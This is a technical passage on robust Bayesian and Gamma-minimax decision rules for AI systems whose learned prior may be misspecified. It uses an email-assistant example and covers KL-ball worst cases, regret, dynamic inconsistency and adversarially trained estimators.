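# Robust Bayesian decisions when an AI system's learned prior may be wrong

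## Sets of priors and worst-case risk

In Bayesian decision theory, a decision maker assigns probabilities to the possible values of the relevant unknowns, updates them when data arrive, and takes the action with the lowest expected loss. The probabilities held before the data arrive form the prior. In a conventional statistical analysis, the prior usually reflects expert judgement. An AI system typically gets its prior from training, for example from earlier tasks or records of human behaviour, and the training material may not resemble the cases the system meets later. A prior that differs from the distribution generating those cases is misspecified.

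Robust Bayesian methods replace the single prior with a set of plausible ones. For each available decision rule, the designer computes the expected loss under the least favourable prior in the set, then picks the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. The set often consists of all distributions within a fixed distance (the radius) of the learned prior, which then serves as the baseline prior.

### One decision about an email

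Suppose an AI assistant has drafted an email and must either send it now or ask the user first. The loss from sending is 0 if the user wants the email sent and 10 if the user does not. The loss from asking is 1 in both cases, because asking interrupts the user. The assistant's baseline prior gives a probability of 0.95 that the user wants the email sent. The expected loss is therefore 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 for sending and 1 for asking, so the assistant sends the email.

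Most decisions also involve some data. Suppose the user has glanced at the draft, and that users write "looks good" 80% of the time when they want the email sent and 20% of the time when they do not. These conditional probabilities are the likelihood. Bayes' rule combines them with the prior to give the posterior, the probability after seeing the data. If the user writes "looks good", the posterior rises to about 0.99. If not, it falls to about 0.83, the average loss from sending is 1.74, and asking is the better choice.

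The best rule under this prior is thus to send after the comment and to ask otherwise. Its risk is its expected loss with the unknown fact held fixed. If the user wants the email sent, the risk is 0.2, because the comment is missing a fifth of the time and the assistant then asks needlessly. If the user does not want it sent, the risk is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8. The Bayes risk averages the risk R(θ, δ) of a rule δ over the prior π for the unknown fact θ:

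$$r(\pi,\delta)=\int R(\theta,\delta)\,d\pi(\theta)$$

Here the Bayes risk is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 2.8 = 0.33. One can find the rule with the lowest Bayes risk by comparing whole rules in advance, or by waiting for the data and minimising the expected loss under the posterior. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read (2021) explain in *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* that, with a single prior, both methods give the same rule under weak conditions.

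### From one prior to a set

Now suppose we can't be sure the 0.95 is right. It may have come from users of an earlier product, and the true rate among current users could be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.99. Ignoring the comment for now, sending has an expected loss of 1.5 at a rate of 0.85, while asking still has a loss of 1. An assistant that judges each action by its worst case will therefore ask, even though 0.95 is well inside the range.

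Write Γ (gamma) for the set of priors. The Gamma-minimax rule has the smallest worst-case Bayes risk:

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta}\;\max_{\pi\in\Gamma}\; r(\pi,\delta)$$

If Γ holds a single prior, there is nothing to maximise over and the formula gives the ordinary Bayes rule. If Γ holds every possible prior, the worst one for a given rule puts all its probability on the value of θ where the risk is highest, since no average can exceed its largest term. The formula then gives the minimax rule, which minimises the highest risk over all θ. With the user's comment back in play, the email example looks like this:

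| Rule | Bayes risk at 0.95 | Worst case, 0.85 to 0.99 | Worst case, all priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always send | 0.5 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Always ask | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Send after the comment, otherwise ask | 0.33 | 0.59 | 2.8 |

The minimax assistant asks about every email, whatever the user has written. Asking this often is a serious drawback of its caution, so most papers use a restricted set of priors instead. The range from 0.85 to 0.99 lets the data affect the assistant's decision.

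*Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (Vimalajeewa and Vidakovic, 2022) describes the rule as a game in which an opponent picks the prior from Γ that is worst for the statistician. If the order of moves doesn't affect the outcome, the Gamma-minimax rule is the Bayes rule for that worst-case prior. This holds in the example, where the rule that follows the comment does worst at 0.85, and an assistant with 0.85 as its only prior would choose the same rule.

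Worst-case priors can look odd. Vimalajeewa and Vidakovic study a noisy measurement of a quantity between −m and m. Every prior in their set gives the same fixed probability to zero and may spread the rest in any way over the interval. For small enough m, the worst-case prior puts all the rest on the two endpoints. Few people would honestly hold this prior. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, similarly note that the least favourable prior for a minimax rule depends on the criterion and the available rules, and need not represent anyone's beliefs.

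The minimax criterion comes from the general theory of decision rules that Wald (1950) set out in *Statistical Decision Functions*. Herbert Robbins proposed the Gamma-minimax approach in 1951, and I. J. Good's work on it followed in 1952. James Berger's writings of 1984 and 1985 treated it comprehensively as part of robust Bayesian statistics. Good later offered a psychological reason for using sets of priors, which Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019) quote in *Estimation under Ambiguity*. He argued that people can judge that one probability is larger than another but cannot judge exact probabilities. The multiple-priors model of Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) is a closely related idea in economics, and *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* (2022) draws the connection explicitly.

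With a set of priors, choosing a whole rule in advance and choosing an action after seeing the data can give different answers, which does not happen in ordinary Bayesian analysis. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) gives an example in which the effect of a policy lies either between −3 and −1 or between 1 and 3, with probability one half each, and every prior in the set has a mean effect of zero. Approving the policy therefore has an expected loss of zero under every prior. Suppose a signal then shows the sign of the effect correctly with probability p. If the decision maker takes the worst case separately after each signal, the worst-case losses from approving average 2p − 1, or 0.8 for a signal that is right nine times in ten, so approval looks worse as the signal becomes more accurate.

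This happens because the opponent may use one prior after a positive signal and another after a negative one, and the two together need not have a mean of zero. Lim takes the advance version as the benchmark. He would allow the conditional version only where the doubt concerns how probability is spread among parameter values that imply the same distribution of data, and no restriction links one group of such values to another. The conditional version is usually much easier to compute, but Giacomini and colleagues point out that it may select an inadmissible rule, one for which some other rule does at least as well at every parameter value and better at some. Under standard conditions, the advance version avoids this.

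### Loss and regret

The worst case can also be measured by regret instead of loss. Regret is the loss from the chosen action minus the loss from the action that would have been best given the truth. If the user wants the email sent, asking has a regret of 1 and sending has none. If the user does not, asking is best and has no regret, while sending has a regret of 10 − 1 = 9. If the user wants the email sent with probability p, expected regret is 9(1 − p) for sending and p for asking.

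At the baseline of 0.95 these come to 0.45 and 0.95. The difference is 0.5, exactly as with loss. Lim and Park give the general reason: under a single prior, regret measures every rule against the same expected benchmark, so the ranking cannot change. The benchmark varies from prior to prior, however, and with a set of priors the two criteria can disagree. Let the range run from 0.895 to 0.99. The worst-case loss is 1.05 for sending and 1 for asking, which favours asking. The worst-case regret is 0.945 for sending and 0.99 for asking, which favours sending. (An assistant that may randomise can do better than either on regret. If it sends one email in ten at random and asks about the rest, expected regret is 0.9 at every p.)

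*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) identifies a drawback of the worst-case loss criterion, which is sensitive to terms that no action can affect. Suppose that the email confirms a purchase, and that a user who wants it sent will pay 20 whether or not the assistant asks first. Over the original range of 0.85 to 0.99, the worst-case loss becomes 19.9 for sending and 20.8 for asking, so the payment makes the assistant send even though the assistant cannot affect it. Regret subtracts out the payment and still favours asking. However, a new option can change the benchmark used to calculate regret, and with it the ranking of the old options, even if the assistant never takes the new one. Both criteria are in use, and regret also serves as a training objective for language models. Using regret still requires a choice between the advance and conditional versions, and *Robust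 Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) cautions that the robust Bayes criteria in the literature do not in general agree.

### Building the set

A range is a natural set when the unknown is a single probability, but more complex problems need other kinds of set. An epsilon-contamination set contains every mixture that gives weight 1 − ε to the baseline prior and weight ε to some other distribution from a stated class. A designer can also set bounds on averages or on the probabilities of particular events, as *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge* (2020) does. Such bounds may still allow a wide range of priors, since very different distributions can share the same mean and variance. Bonhomme (2019), in *Discussion of "Estimation under Ambiguity"*, warns that a worst case over a large class may be uninformative, which is a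 reason to centre the class on a baseline.

A centred set needs a measure of distance, and the table below lists five common ones. P is a candidate prior, Q is the baseline, and the sums run over the possible values x. The third column gives the distance from the email baseline of 0.95 to a candidate of 0.85.

| Distance | Formula | 0.85 from 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | $\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$ | 0.070 |
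| Chi-squared divergence | $\sum_x \frac{(P(x)-Q(x))^2}{Q(x)}$ | 0.211 |
| Total variation | $\max_A \lvert P(A)-Q(A)\rvert$ over events A | 0.1 |
| Wasserstein distance | $\min_{\gamma}\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[d(X,Y)]$ | 0.1 |
| MMD | $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,k(X,X')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y)+\mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y')}$ | 0.141 |

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the expected log ratio of the two distributions, and chi-squared divergence is the variance of their ratio under Q. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. For the Wasserstein distance, imagine each distribution as a pile of sand. γ is a plan for reshaping one pile into the other, d(X, Y) is the distance from Y to X that a grain moves, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that any plan achieves. MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) uses a kernel k, which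 scores how similar two points are. It compares the average similarity within each distribution to the average similarity across them, with X and X′ drawn independently from P, and Y and Y′ from Q. The last two figures in the table assume a distance of 1 between the two outcomes, and a kernel equal to 1 for identical outcomes and 0 for different ones.

The radii are not comparable across rows, and the choice of distance matters most when the baseline has left something out. Suppose the user might want the email sent to a different address, but the baseline gives this zero probability because it never came up in training. For a candidate that gives it a probability of 0.001, the KL and chi-squared formulas divide by zero, so both distances are infinite and no KL or chi-squared ball of finite radius contains the candidate. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann,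 2024) derives this property for a wider family of divergences. A larger radius only allows larger shifts of probability within the baseline's support, the set of possibilities to which it already gives positive probability.

Kuhn and colleagues also describe balls that use KL divergence with the arguments reversed, so that the baseline comes first. Distributions in such a ball can give probability to outcomes that the baseline rules out, but they cannot rule out any outcome that the baseline allows.

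Wasserstein and MMD balls can include the different address, because moving a thousandth of the probability there shifts the distribution only a small distance from the baseline. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that a Wasserstein ball of radius zero contains only the baseline, and that once the radius reaches the greatest distance between any two possibilities, the ball contains every distribution that puts all its mass on one point. A designer can therefore move from the Bayes rule to the minimax rule by increasing the radius. But someone must specify how far apart the possibilities are, which is easy for quantities such as demand or temperature and much harder for human intentions. A total variation ball can also add possibilities, with a combined probability up to its radius, although Kuhn and colleagues report that most existing work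 rules this out with an extra restriction.

*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) found in numerical tests that Wasserstein balls gave more realistic worst-case distributions than a divergence-based alternative. KL balls are still popular, partly because their worst-case prior has a simple closed form.

### Errors in the prior and errors in the likelihood

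The assistant in the example may have the wrong prior, if 0.95 is off, or the wrong likelihood, if users write "looks good" at rates other than 80% and 20%. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent separate doubts about how to weigh alternative models from doubts about whether the models give the right probabilities. They argue that a decision maker may have different amounts of confidence in the weights and in the models.

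More data often correct an error in the prior. Suppose the assistant could observe several independent signals, each as informative as the comment. Three negative signals in a row would lower its probability from 0.95 to 0.23, so even a prior that was far too high would soon stop mattering. But more data can't correct two kinds of error. No evidence can raise a probability of zero, and in some models part of the prior stays the same however much data one collects. Giacomini and colleagues devote much of their review to economic models of this second kind.

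More data can worsen the effect of an error in the likelihood. Suppose users write "looks good" 80% of the time out of politeness, whether or not they want the email sent. If the assistant treats each comment as evidence that they do, it becomes nearly certain as comments accumulate that every user wants every email sent. Robustness over priors offers little protection, because the assistant updates every prior in the set with the same faulty likelihood.

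Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which Kuhn and colleagues survey, selects the action with the best worst-case expected result over an ambiguity set, which is a set of distributions for the uncertain quantity that determines the loss. If that quantity is the unknown parameter and the loss is the risk of a rule, DRO and Gamma-minimax are the same problem. Many applications instead place the set around a forecast of the outcome itself, such as next week's demand. The forecast already combines a prior with a likelihood, so the set can cover errors in both, but it doesn't show which one is wrong.

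### How AI systems acquire a prior

An AI system can acquire a prior from earlier tasks, as when a designer fits a distribution to what past users wanted and applies it to the next user. This goes wrong if the new users differ from the past ones, or if there were too few past users to estimate the distribution well. Pretraining can produce a prior that nobody writes down, because a network that has learned to predict the answers to many training problems behaves, on a new problem, as though some kinds of problem were more likely than others. A system can learn from human demonstrations by inferring what people are trying to achieve from what they do, so its prior depends on an assumption about how closely people's behaviour tracks their goals. Developers also collect comparisons, in which people pick the better of two responses, and use them to train a reward model to predict how good people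 would judge any response to be. The developers then use its scores in place of human judgement on responses that nobody has rated.

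## An estimate that hedges over a KL ball of priors

An error in the prior does the most lasting damage where the data can never correct it. In *Estimation under Ambiguity*, Giacomini and colleagues put a KL ball around the part of the prior that the data cannot update. Their worked example is the wage elasticity of labour supply in the US, which is the percentage by which the amount of work people are willing to do rises when wages rise by 1%.

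### What the data leave open

The data are quarterly growth rates of wages and employment from 1970 to 2014. Each observation depends on two curves, workers' supply of labour and employers' demand for it, and random shocks shift both. Once the model has accounted for earlier quarters, the data provide three numbers about the curves: the variance of wage growth, the variance of employment growth, and their covariance. The model has four unknowns, because each curve has a slope and a typical size of shock. Many combinations of the four produce the same three numbers, so even unlimited data could not determine which combination is correct. Economists call such a model partially identified.

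The data still limit the supply elasticity to a range. Suppose higher wages never reduce supply or increase demand, and wages and employment tend to rise together. Then the supply elasticity must be at least the covariance of wage and employment growth divided by the variance of wage growth, and at most the variance of employment growth divided by that covariance. Every value in this range, called the identified set, fits the data equally well. Giacomini and colleagues estimate that it runs from about 0 to 5.2.

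Write φ for everything the data can reveal and α for the elasticity. The prior splits into a prior for φ and a prior for α given φ. The likelihood of the data x depends on φ alone, so Bayes' rule gives

$$\pi(\alpha,\phi\mid x)\;\propto\;\ell(x\mid\phi)\,\pi(\phi)\,\pi(\alpha\mid\phi)$$

The data update the prior for φ but not the prior for α given φ. As the sample grows, φ becomes known almost exactly, and the posterior for α converges to the prior for α given that value of φ.

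The baseline prior in the example comes from a 2015 paper by Baumeister and Hamilton, who surveyed earlier studies and found that most estimates of the supply elasticity fell between 0.1 and 2.2. They chose a bell-shaped curve, cut off at zero, that puts 90% of its probability in that range. The survey supports the range but gives little reason to choose that particular shape. The posterior is highest near zero, and since the likelihood is flat across the identified set, that concentration comes entirely from the prior.

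Giacomini and colleagues therefore keep a single prior for φ. For each φ, they consider every conditional prior for α within a fixed KL radius of the baseline. They report the estimate that minimizes the worst-case posterior expected squared error over these priors.

### The worst case in a KL ball

To compute this estimate, one needs the worst prior in the ball for any given candidate. The derivation is the same for every decision problem. Suppose the unknown has finitely many possible values, the baseline Q gives value i the probability qᵢ, and the action under consideration has loss ℓᵢ there. An opponent chooses new probabilities pᵢ to solve

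$$\max_{p}\;\sum_i p_i\ell_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}\le\rho,\qquad \sum_i p_i=1$$

where ρ is the radius. Attach a multiplier λ to the first constraint and ξ to the second. The Lagrangian is

$$\sum_i p_i\ell_i-\lambda\Big(\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}-\rho\Big)-\xi\Big(\sum_i p_i-1\Big)$$

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each pᵢ is zero:

$$\ell_i-\lambda\Big(\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}+1\Big)-\xi=0$$

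Solving for pᵢ gives qᵢ exp(ℓᵢ/λ) times a constant that is the same for every i. The probabilities must add up to one, which fixes the constant:

$$p_i^*=\frac{q_i\,e^{\ell_i/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_Q[e^{\ell/\lambda}]}$$

The opponent multiplies each baseline probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, which statisticians call exponential tilting. A smaller λ makes the tilt steeper.

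A short rearrangement confirms that the tilted prior P* is the worst one. For any P with finite KL divergence from Q,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_Q[e^{\ell/\lambda}]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P^*)$$

KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions coincide. The left side is therefore largest at P*, where it equals λ log E[exp(ℓ/λ)]. To get the worst-case loss for a given radius, add back λρ and minimise over λ:

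$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_Q[e^{\ell/\lambda}]+\lambda\rho\Big\}$$

At λ = 0, the first term means the largest loss that the baseline allows. The formula replaces a search over all the distributions in the ball with a search over one number, λ. The expression in brackets is convex in λ, so a computer finds the minimum quickly.

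The formula also applies outside partially identified models. Watson and Holmes (2014) use the same tilted form in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*. They point out that when the loss is linear in the unknown, this form is the Esscher transform, which actuaries use to price options. Developers also apply the formula to reward scores when they tune a language model with an ensemble of reward models.

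To find the estimate in a partially identified model, the computer draws many values of φ from its posterior and, for each one, many values of α from the baseline. Then, for each candidate estimate on a grid, it finds λ for every φ and averages the tilted losses. Giacomini and colleagues show that a single best estimate of φ can replace all the draws of φ in a large sample, and they use the maximum likelihood estimate this way in the labour example. They also prove that, for any given radius, the recommended estimate is the same whether the ball surrounds the prior for everything the data leave open or only the prior for α.

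### Fixing the radius or fixing the penalty

We can apply the formula to the email assistant, leaving aside the user's comment. Sending has a loss of 10 if the email is unwanted, which has a baseline probability of 0.05, and asking always has a loss of 1. The opponent can only raise the probability that the email is unwanted, and the table shows how far it can do so at each radius. Radii are in nats, the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms.

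| Radius in nats | Worst-case probability that the email is unwanted | Worst-case loss from sending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| 0.021 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| 3.0 | 1 | 10 |

The assistant switches from sending to asking when the worst-case probability passes 0.10, which happens at a radius of 0.10 log(0.10/0.05) + 0.90 log(0.90/0.95), or about 0.021 nats. Even very small balls have a visible effect, because the added loss grows roughly with the square root of the radius when the radius is small. Raising the worst-case probability from 0.05 to 0.06 takes a radius of 0.001 nats, and raising it to 0.07 takes almost four times as much. At a radius of log(1/0.05), just under 3.0 nats, the ball includes the prior under which nobody wants their email sent.

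A designer can also fix λ and drop the radius. The opponent may then choose any prior but pays λ for every nat of distance from the baseline, and the designer ranks actions by λ log E[exp(ℓ/λ)]. This penalty form comes from robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers for systems with uncertain dynamics. For the email, sending scores

$$\lambda\log\big(0.95+0.05\,e^{10/\lambda}\big)$$

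and asking scores 1 whatever λ is. The two are equal near λ = 7.3. With a larger λ the assistant sends, and with a smaller one it asks.

At λ = 7.3, the opponent's best reply to sending is to raise the probability of an unwanted email to 0.17. This is 0.098 nats from the baseline, nearly five times the radius of 0.021 nats at which the decision flips in the radius form. Against asking, the opponent gains nothing by moving, so it stays at the baseline. A single penalty therefore implies a different radius for each action. The penalty at which the decision flips also depends on the units of the loss. If every loss doubles, that penalty rises to about 14.6, while the radius at which the decision flips stays at 0.021 nats.

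Giacomini and colleagues prefer a fixed radius to a fixed penalty, although a fixed penalty would be simpler to analyse and compute. They want the set of priors to express how far the researcher trusts the baseline, and with a fixed penalty the set would change with the loss function.

### How the estimate moves as the ball grows

At a radius of zero, the labour estimate is the ordinary Bayesian one, the posterior mean under the baseline prior. It rises as the radius grows, because the ball then includes priors that put much more probability on high elasticities. At a radius of 2, the highest posterior mean from the ball reaches the middle of the identified set. At a radius of 8, the posterior means cover nearly all of the identified set, and the estimate is at the midpoint, about 2.6.

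In the limit, the opponent can put almost all the probability on whichever end of the identified set is farther from the estimate, and the midpoint minimizes that distance. The shape of the baseline no longer matters, but its support still does. If the baseline had excluded elasticities above 3, the opponent could not have put any probability on them at any radius. In large samples, a uniform prior over the identified set also gives the midpoint, and Giacomini and colleagues offer this as a new justification for using the uniform prior as a default.

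A radius of 0.5 nats means little to a labour economist. The paper therefore translates each radius into a statement about the prior that an economist can judge, such as the lowest probability that any prior in the set gives to elasticities between 0.1 and 2.2:

| Radius | Lowest prior probability of an elasticity between 0.1 and 2.2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.53 |
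| 2 | 0.37 |

At a radius of 0.5, the prior median can range from 0.34 to 1.28, compared with 0.80 for the baseline prior. Giacomini and colleagues suggest this radius for someone who thinks the prior mean lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and who finds the most extreme priors in the set as believable as the baseline.

This method relies on the researcher's knowledge being sound. The baseline prior summarises earlier studies, so if those studies share a bias, the ball has the wrong centre. A radius chosen to match the same studies would then be too small, and new data of the same kind would never reveal the mistake, because the model is partially identified.

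### Deciding before or after the data

Giacomini and colleagues take the worst case after seeing the data, mainly because this is easier to compute. They say they do not mean to settle whether this is the right approach. The timing can change the decision, as in the email assistant example. Here we measure the worst case by regret and let the share of users who want their email sent be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.99. The user has just written "looks good".

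If the assistant minimizes worst-case expected regret at this point, it asks, because the worst case is 1.00 for asking (under the 0.99 prior) and 1.29 for sending (under the 0.6 prior). It would also have asked if the user had written nothing.

Now suppose the assistant had to choose a whole rule in advance. It would weight each regret by the probability of receiving the comment, which is 0.56 under the 0.6 prior and 0.79 under the 0.99 prior. Sending after the comment contributes 0.56 × 1.29 = 0.72, and asking contributes 0.79 × 1.00 = 0.79. Adding the regret from asking when there is no comment brings the totals to 0.84 for sending only after the comment and 0.99 for always asking. The best advance rule therefore sends after the comment, but an assistant that recalculated on reading the comment would ask instead, which decision theorists call dynamic inconsistency.

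Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, attribute such reversals to a difference between two games. In both, the decision maker plays against a bookie who picks a distribution from the set, but what the bookie knows when he picks differs between the games. They also characterise the special cases in which the minimax rule amounts to ordinary conditioning on the data or to ignoring the data.

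Lim gives an exact description of the second game for the case where every prior in the set predicts the data equally well. In that case, taking the worst case after seeing the data is equivalent to choosing a rule in advance against a larger set of priors, because the opponent may choose a different prior for each possible observation. The set grows in two ways. First, the opponent may let the distribution of α within the identified set depend on the data. No evidence could contradict this, and Lim accepts it as genuine caution. Second, the opponent may end up with priors that the decision maker had excluded, which Lim regards as an error.

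Building a separate KL ball at each φ, as in the labour example, avoids the error, but a single KL ball around the whole prior generally does not, because it also lets the prior for φ vary. Giacomini and colleagues chose their construction partly for convenience, and Lim's theorem is a further reason to use it. Lim also proves that, with sets of this kind, a more informative experiment never lowers the value of the decision problem, so the decision maker has no reason to avoid evidence.

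The two versions can still disagree for sets that pass Lim's test. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* studies a policy maker who can randomise, has a two-point prior over what the data can reveal, and allows any prior over the rest. The advance and conditional rules differ whenever the data might leave it unclear which action is better. Randomising can be optimal even after the policy maker sees the data, whereas it is never necessary with a single prior.

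Committing in advance can also give strange results. Suppose doctors assign patients to an old or a new treatment by tossing a fair coin. The rule with the smallest worst-case regret over all possible success rates takes a majority vote. Each success on the new treatment or failure on the old one counts as a vote for the new treatment, and every other outcome counts as a vote for the old one. Lim and Park revisit an example from Stoye in which 550 of 1,000 patients succeed on the old treatment and 99 of 100 succeed on the new one. The rule picks the old treatment by 551 votes to 549, even though its success rate is 55% and the new treatment's is 99%.

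Lim and Park prove that every worst-case prior behind this rule puts all its probability on success rates that differ by one fixed amount, here about 0.023. The observed difference is 0.44, with a standard error of about 0.019, but updating cannot move probability to differences the prior excludes. A fair coin would almost never split 1,100 patients this unevenly. However, they also simulated trials with 1,000 patients and found a non-negligible chance that the rule keeps the old treatment when a standard significance test favours the new one, particularly when success rates are close to 0 or 1.

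Their remedy is a class of criteria that are consistent by construction. The decision maker states in advance how probable each possible dataset is and what set of beliefs she will hold after seeing it. She then picks the rule with the smallest worst-case expected loss under those later beliefs, averaged over datasets. The later beliefs may come from updating a set of priors or from a less Bayesian method, such as a confidence region. Assigning probabilities to datasets requires less than a full prior over the parameters, but it is still a substantial requirement.

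One way to compute an advance rule is to search for it numerically, by training a neural network against an adversarial prior.

### Worst-case priors that the data contradict

A worst case computed after seeing the data treats every prior in the set equally, however badly it predicted those data. Suppose the assistant's set includes a prior under which only 1% of users want their email sent, and a user makes three independent approving comments. The probability of these comments was 0.49 under the baseline and 0.013 under the 1% prior. The 1% prior still determines the decision, although the data have largely discredited it. Even after the comments, it gives a probability of only 0.39 that the user wants the email sent, so the assistant asks.

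Houman Owhadi, Clint Scovel and Tim Sullivan found an extreme form of this problem, which they called the brittleness of Bayesian inference. They showed that when the opponent may also slightly change the probabilities that each model assigns to the data, sufficiently precise data can allow the posterior answer to land almost anywhere in its possible range. The email example can show how this happens. Suppose the assistant records the user's reply time to the millisecond, and the observed time had a probability of 0.001 whether or not the user wanted the email sent. An opponent who may shift the model of users who want the email sent by 0.001 in total variation can make that exact time impossible under that model. The assistant then becomes certain that the email is unwanted. The two models together now give the observed time a probability of only 0.00005, down from 0.001, but the conditional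 criterion does not penalise this worse prediction. If the clock were ten times finer, a tenth of the shift would be enough.

Giacomini and colleagues avoid the problem by varying only the part of the prior that the data cannot revise. All their priors share one prior for φ and one likelihood, so they all give the observed data the same probability, and the worst case cannot be a prior that fits the data worse than the others. The spread of posterior answers then measures only how much the data leave open. This also removes a dispute over how to update a set of priors. Some rules update every prior and others update only the priors that gave the data the highest probability, but here they all produce the same set of posteriors.

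The email assistant's 0.95 is a belief that the data can revise, so this defence would leave the assistant with a single prior and no protection. For such cases, Giacomini and colleagues suggest keeping only the priors that give the data a probability above some threshold, but they leave this to future work. Their method also doesn't protect against an error in the likelihood or in the prior for φ, because it holds both fixed.

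### A worst case that changes with the decision

The tilted prior depends on the loss, so it changes with the action the assistant is considering. The opponent makes unwanted emails more common when the assistant considers sending the email, and rarer when it considers deleting the draft. This would be incoherent if the worst-case prior were read as a belief about users, because what users want does not depend on what the assistant is about to do.

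In the radius form, however, the researcher fixes the set before specifying any loss, and the loss only determines which member is the worst case for a given action. Watson and Holmes also defend the KL ball itself. KL divergence is the expected increase in log-loss from using an approximate model when outcomes follow another distribution, and they consider the tilted form of the worst case easy to interpret because it shows which errors in the model would hurt the decision most.

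Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Some comments about James Watson's and Chris Holmes' "Approximate Models and Robust Decisions"*, are not persuaded that mathematical convenience makes a KL ball statistically meaningful. Watson and Holmes draw the ball around the distribution used for the decision, which after an update is a posterior. Robert and Rousseau think every distribution in such a ball presumably corresponds to some prior and likelihood for one fixed dataset. But they doubt that the worst-case distribution is a genuine posterior for all datasets, unless one accepts priors that depend on the data.

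Giacomini and colleagues draw the ball around the prior, which answers the first question because every posterior in their set comes from an explicit prior and likelihood. The second doubt still applies, because the worst-case prior depends on their estimate, which depends on the data. Lim also lets the opponent vary the prior with the data, and considers this genuine caution on the ground that no data could contradict it.

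Robert and Rousseau also complain that KL balls are abstract, which makes the radius hard to choose except case by case. They suggest admitting only posteriors that can predict the actual data or reproduce the original optimal decision. Translating the radius into prior probabilities, as in the labour example, is also a case-by-case solution. It works there because economists have earlier estimates of the elasticity to compare with, but it helps much less with a quantity nobody has measured before.

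## A neural network trained against an adversarial prior

A KL ball needs a baseline prior at its centre, and some problems are too complicated for anyone to write one down. Suppose an ecologist has identified the species of 100 specimens and wants to predict how many new species another 200 specimens would add. The answer depends on how many species live at the site and how common each one is, including those not yet seen. A full prior would assign probabilities to every possible list of species and their shares. The ecologist may know only that similar sites usually yield 40 to 55 new species.

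In *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge*, Hongxiang Qiu and Alex Luedtke turn this sort of knowledge into a set of priors. They then train a neural network to perform well under the worst prior in the set.

### A set with no centre

Call each complete list of species shares a model, θ, and let Φ(θ) be the number of new species to expect under it. In the strictest version of the example, the average of Φ under the prior must lie between 45 and 50, and the prior must give at least 95% probability to values of Φ between 40 and 55. Every prior that meets both conditions belongs to the set, whatever it implies about rare species. The general form is

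$$\Gamma=\{\pi:\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[\Phi_k(\theta)]\le c_k,\quad k=1,\dots,K\}$$

Statisticians call these conditions moment constraints. A bound on a probability fits this form because a probability is the average of a function that equals 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. A lower bound fits once both sides are multiplied by −1.

The opponent's best reply has a closed form in a KL ball, but not under moment constraints, where there are infinitely many models to search. Qiu and Luedtke therefore use a finite grid of models and add to it during training.

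### How the training works

The network takes as input the number of species seen once, the number seen twice and so on, along with the predictions of two published estimators. It predicts the number of new species, and before training its prediction is the average of the two estimators' predictions. The risk R(θ, δ_β) of the network δ_β with weights β is its mean squared error on data from model θ.

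The first grid has 2,000 models. In each round, the computer simulates data from the models to estimate the network's risk under each one. The adversary then chooses a probability πⱼ for each model θⱼ:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_j \pi_j R(\theta_j,\delta_\beta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j\pi_j\Phi_k(\theta_j)\le c_k,\quad \sum_j\pi_j=1,\quad \pi_j\ge 0$$

The objective and constraints are linear in the probabilities, so this is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly even with thousands of models. It has a solution that gives positive probability to at most one more model than the number of binding constraints. At most two constraints can bind, because the average of Φ cannot be both 45 and 50, so the worst-case prior needs no more than three of the 2,000 models.

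The network then takes one gradient step to reduce its Bayes risk under that prior:

$$\beta\leftarrow\beta-\eta\,\nabla_\beta\sum_j\pi_jR(\theta_j,\delta_\beta)$$

Here η is the step size, and the computer estimates the gradient from 30 fresh simulation runs. The adversary solves its programme again for the changed network, and the cycle repeats 4,000 times.

Qiu and Luedtke then add 1,000 models to the grid and train for another 200 rounds. They choose these models using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method of random sampling, to favour those that have high risk and also fit the prior information. Models picked purely at random would rarely be difficult for the network. The fit matters because sites with very few species, for example, tend to produce large errors but conflict with the constraints, so the adversary can give them hardly any probability.

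Training ends when a larger grid raises the estimated worst-case risk by no more than 2%. Qiu and Luedtke recommend choosing the worst prior with one set of simulations and estimating the risk under it with another. Using the same set for both would overstate the risk, because the highest of many noisy estimates is usually high partly by chance.

### What the guarantee requires

Qiu and Luedtke prove that, as the grid becomes finer, the best estimators on the grid approach a Gamma-minimax estimator, and their worst-case risk rises to the true minimax value. The proof needs three conditions:

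- The sequence of estimators must have a limit point, which it does if the network's weights stay within fixed bounds.
- The risk must change continuously with the estimator.
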